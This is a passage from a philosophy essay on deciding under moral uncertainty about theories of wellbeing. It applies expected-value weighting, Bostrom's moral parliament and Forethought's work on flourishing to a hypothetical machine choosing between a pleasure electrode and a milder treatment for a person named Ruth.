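Someone who is unsure which theory of wellbeing is true may have good reason not to commit to one, because a machine that always followed the wrong theory would make the same mistake in every life it affected. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend treating doubt about moral theories much like doubt about facts. Where we can compare what is at stake on each theory, they say we should weight what each theory recommends by how likely we think the theory is to be true.

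Suppose a designer is unsure whether hedonism or informed-desire theory is correct, and Ruth has her ordinary values. The electrode would score 10 on hedonism and 2 on informed desires, as in Life A. The machine could instead lift her mood and help her finish her book, leaving her with her pupils and friends. Let us say that this scores 8 for pleasure and 6 for informed desires. If p is the probability that hedonism is true, the electrode has the higher expected score only when

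10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 6(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than two-thirds. Anyone less confident in hedonism should choose the milder treatment. If it also raised her score for listed goods to 6, it would improve on her present life according to every theory in the earlier comparison.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both proposed plans that could appeal to people with different theories of wellbeing. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would limit itself to "emergency first aid" and leave humanity to decide its own future. Preventing fatal accidents and curing painful diseases would help most people on any theory. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires turning the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people to live in and converting the rest, which would give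 hedonists almost everything they want while leaving room for everyone else.

Such plans work because they avoid cases where the theories conflict, or because there are enough resources to divide. Neither is true of Life D. In Life D, Ruth wants the electrode, so the milder treatment would suit the objective-list theorist but not the informed-desire theorist, since it would leave her strongest informed desire unfulfilled. We can give hedonists one galaxy and their opponents another, but Ruth has only one life, and she can't spend all of it in unbroken bliss and half of it teaching.

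The machine might try to remove the conflict by making her want friendship and knowledge, so that her desires matched the list. But that would override the values she has always had, and an informed-desire theorist who judges by earlier desires would object, as they do to the rewritten desires in Life C. In ordinary life the theories mostly agree because people tend to want and enjoy the same few things, but a machine that can change what people want and enjoy can undo that agreement.

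Redesigned minds also make it harder to weigh the theories by probability. Human pleasure has limits, so a score out of 10 is not absurd. Suppose engineering raised the electrode's score on hedonism to 1,000, while an objective-list theorist still gave it 1. A designer who was only 5% sure of hedonism and 95% sure of the list would calculate an expected score of 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1, or about 51, compared with 5 for Ruth's present life. She would have to choose the electrode although she was nearly certain it was bad for Ruth. Bostrom's moral parliament can avoid this, because a theory gets no extra delegates when more is at stake under it, though the delegates would still have to decide what to do with Ruth.

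Recent work on the long-term future suggests that an unsatisfactory compromise between theories could lose a great deal of value. Forethought's *Better Futures*, part of a 2025 series from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the value of surviving with the value of flourishing. In its example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The percentages are illustrative, and they concern the value of the whole future, not just wellbeing. But if a compromise gave people a life that was tolerable on each theory and excellent on none, much of the loss could come from people surviving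 without flourishing.

It might be better to wait until people know more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. A temporary compromise could give them time to find the answer if they would, but it might become permanent if they wouldn't. Waiting also isn't neutral for everyone. If Ruth asked for her electrode tomorrow, a machine that told her to wait until philosophers agreed would be following the objective list in the meantime.
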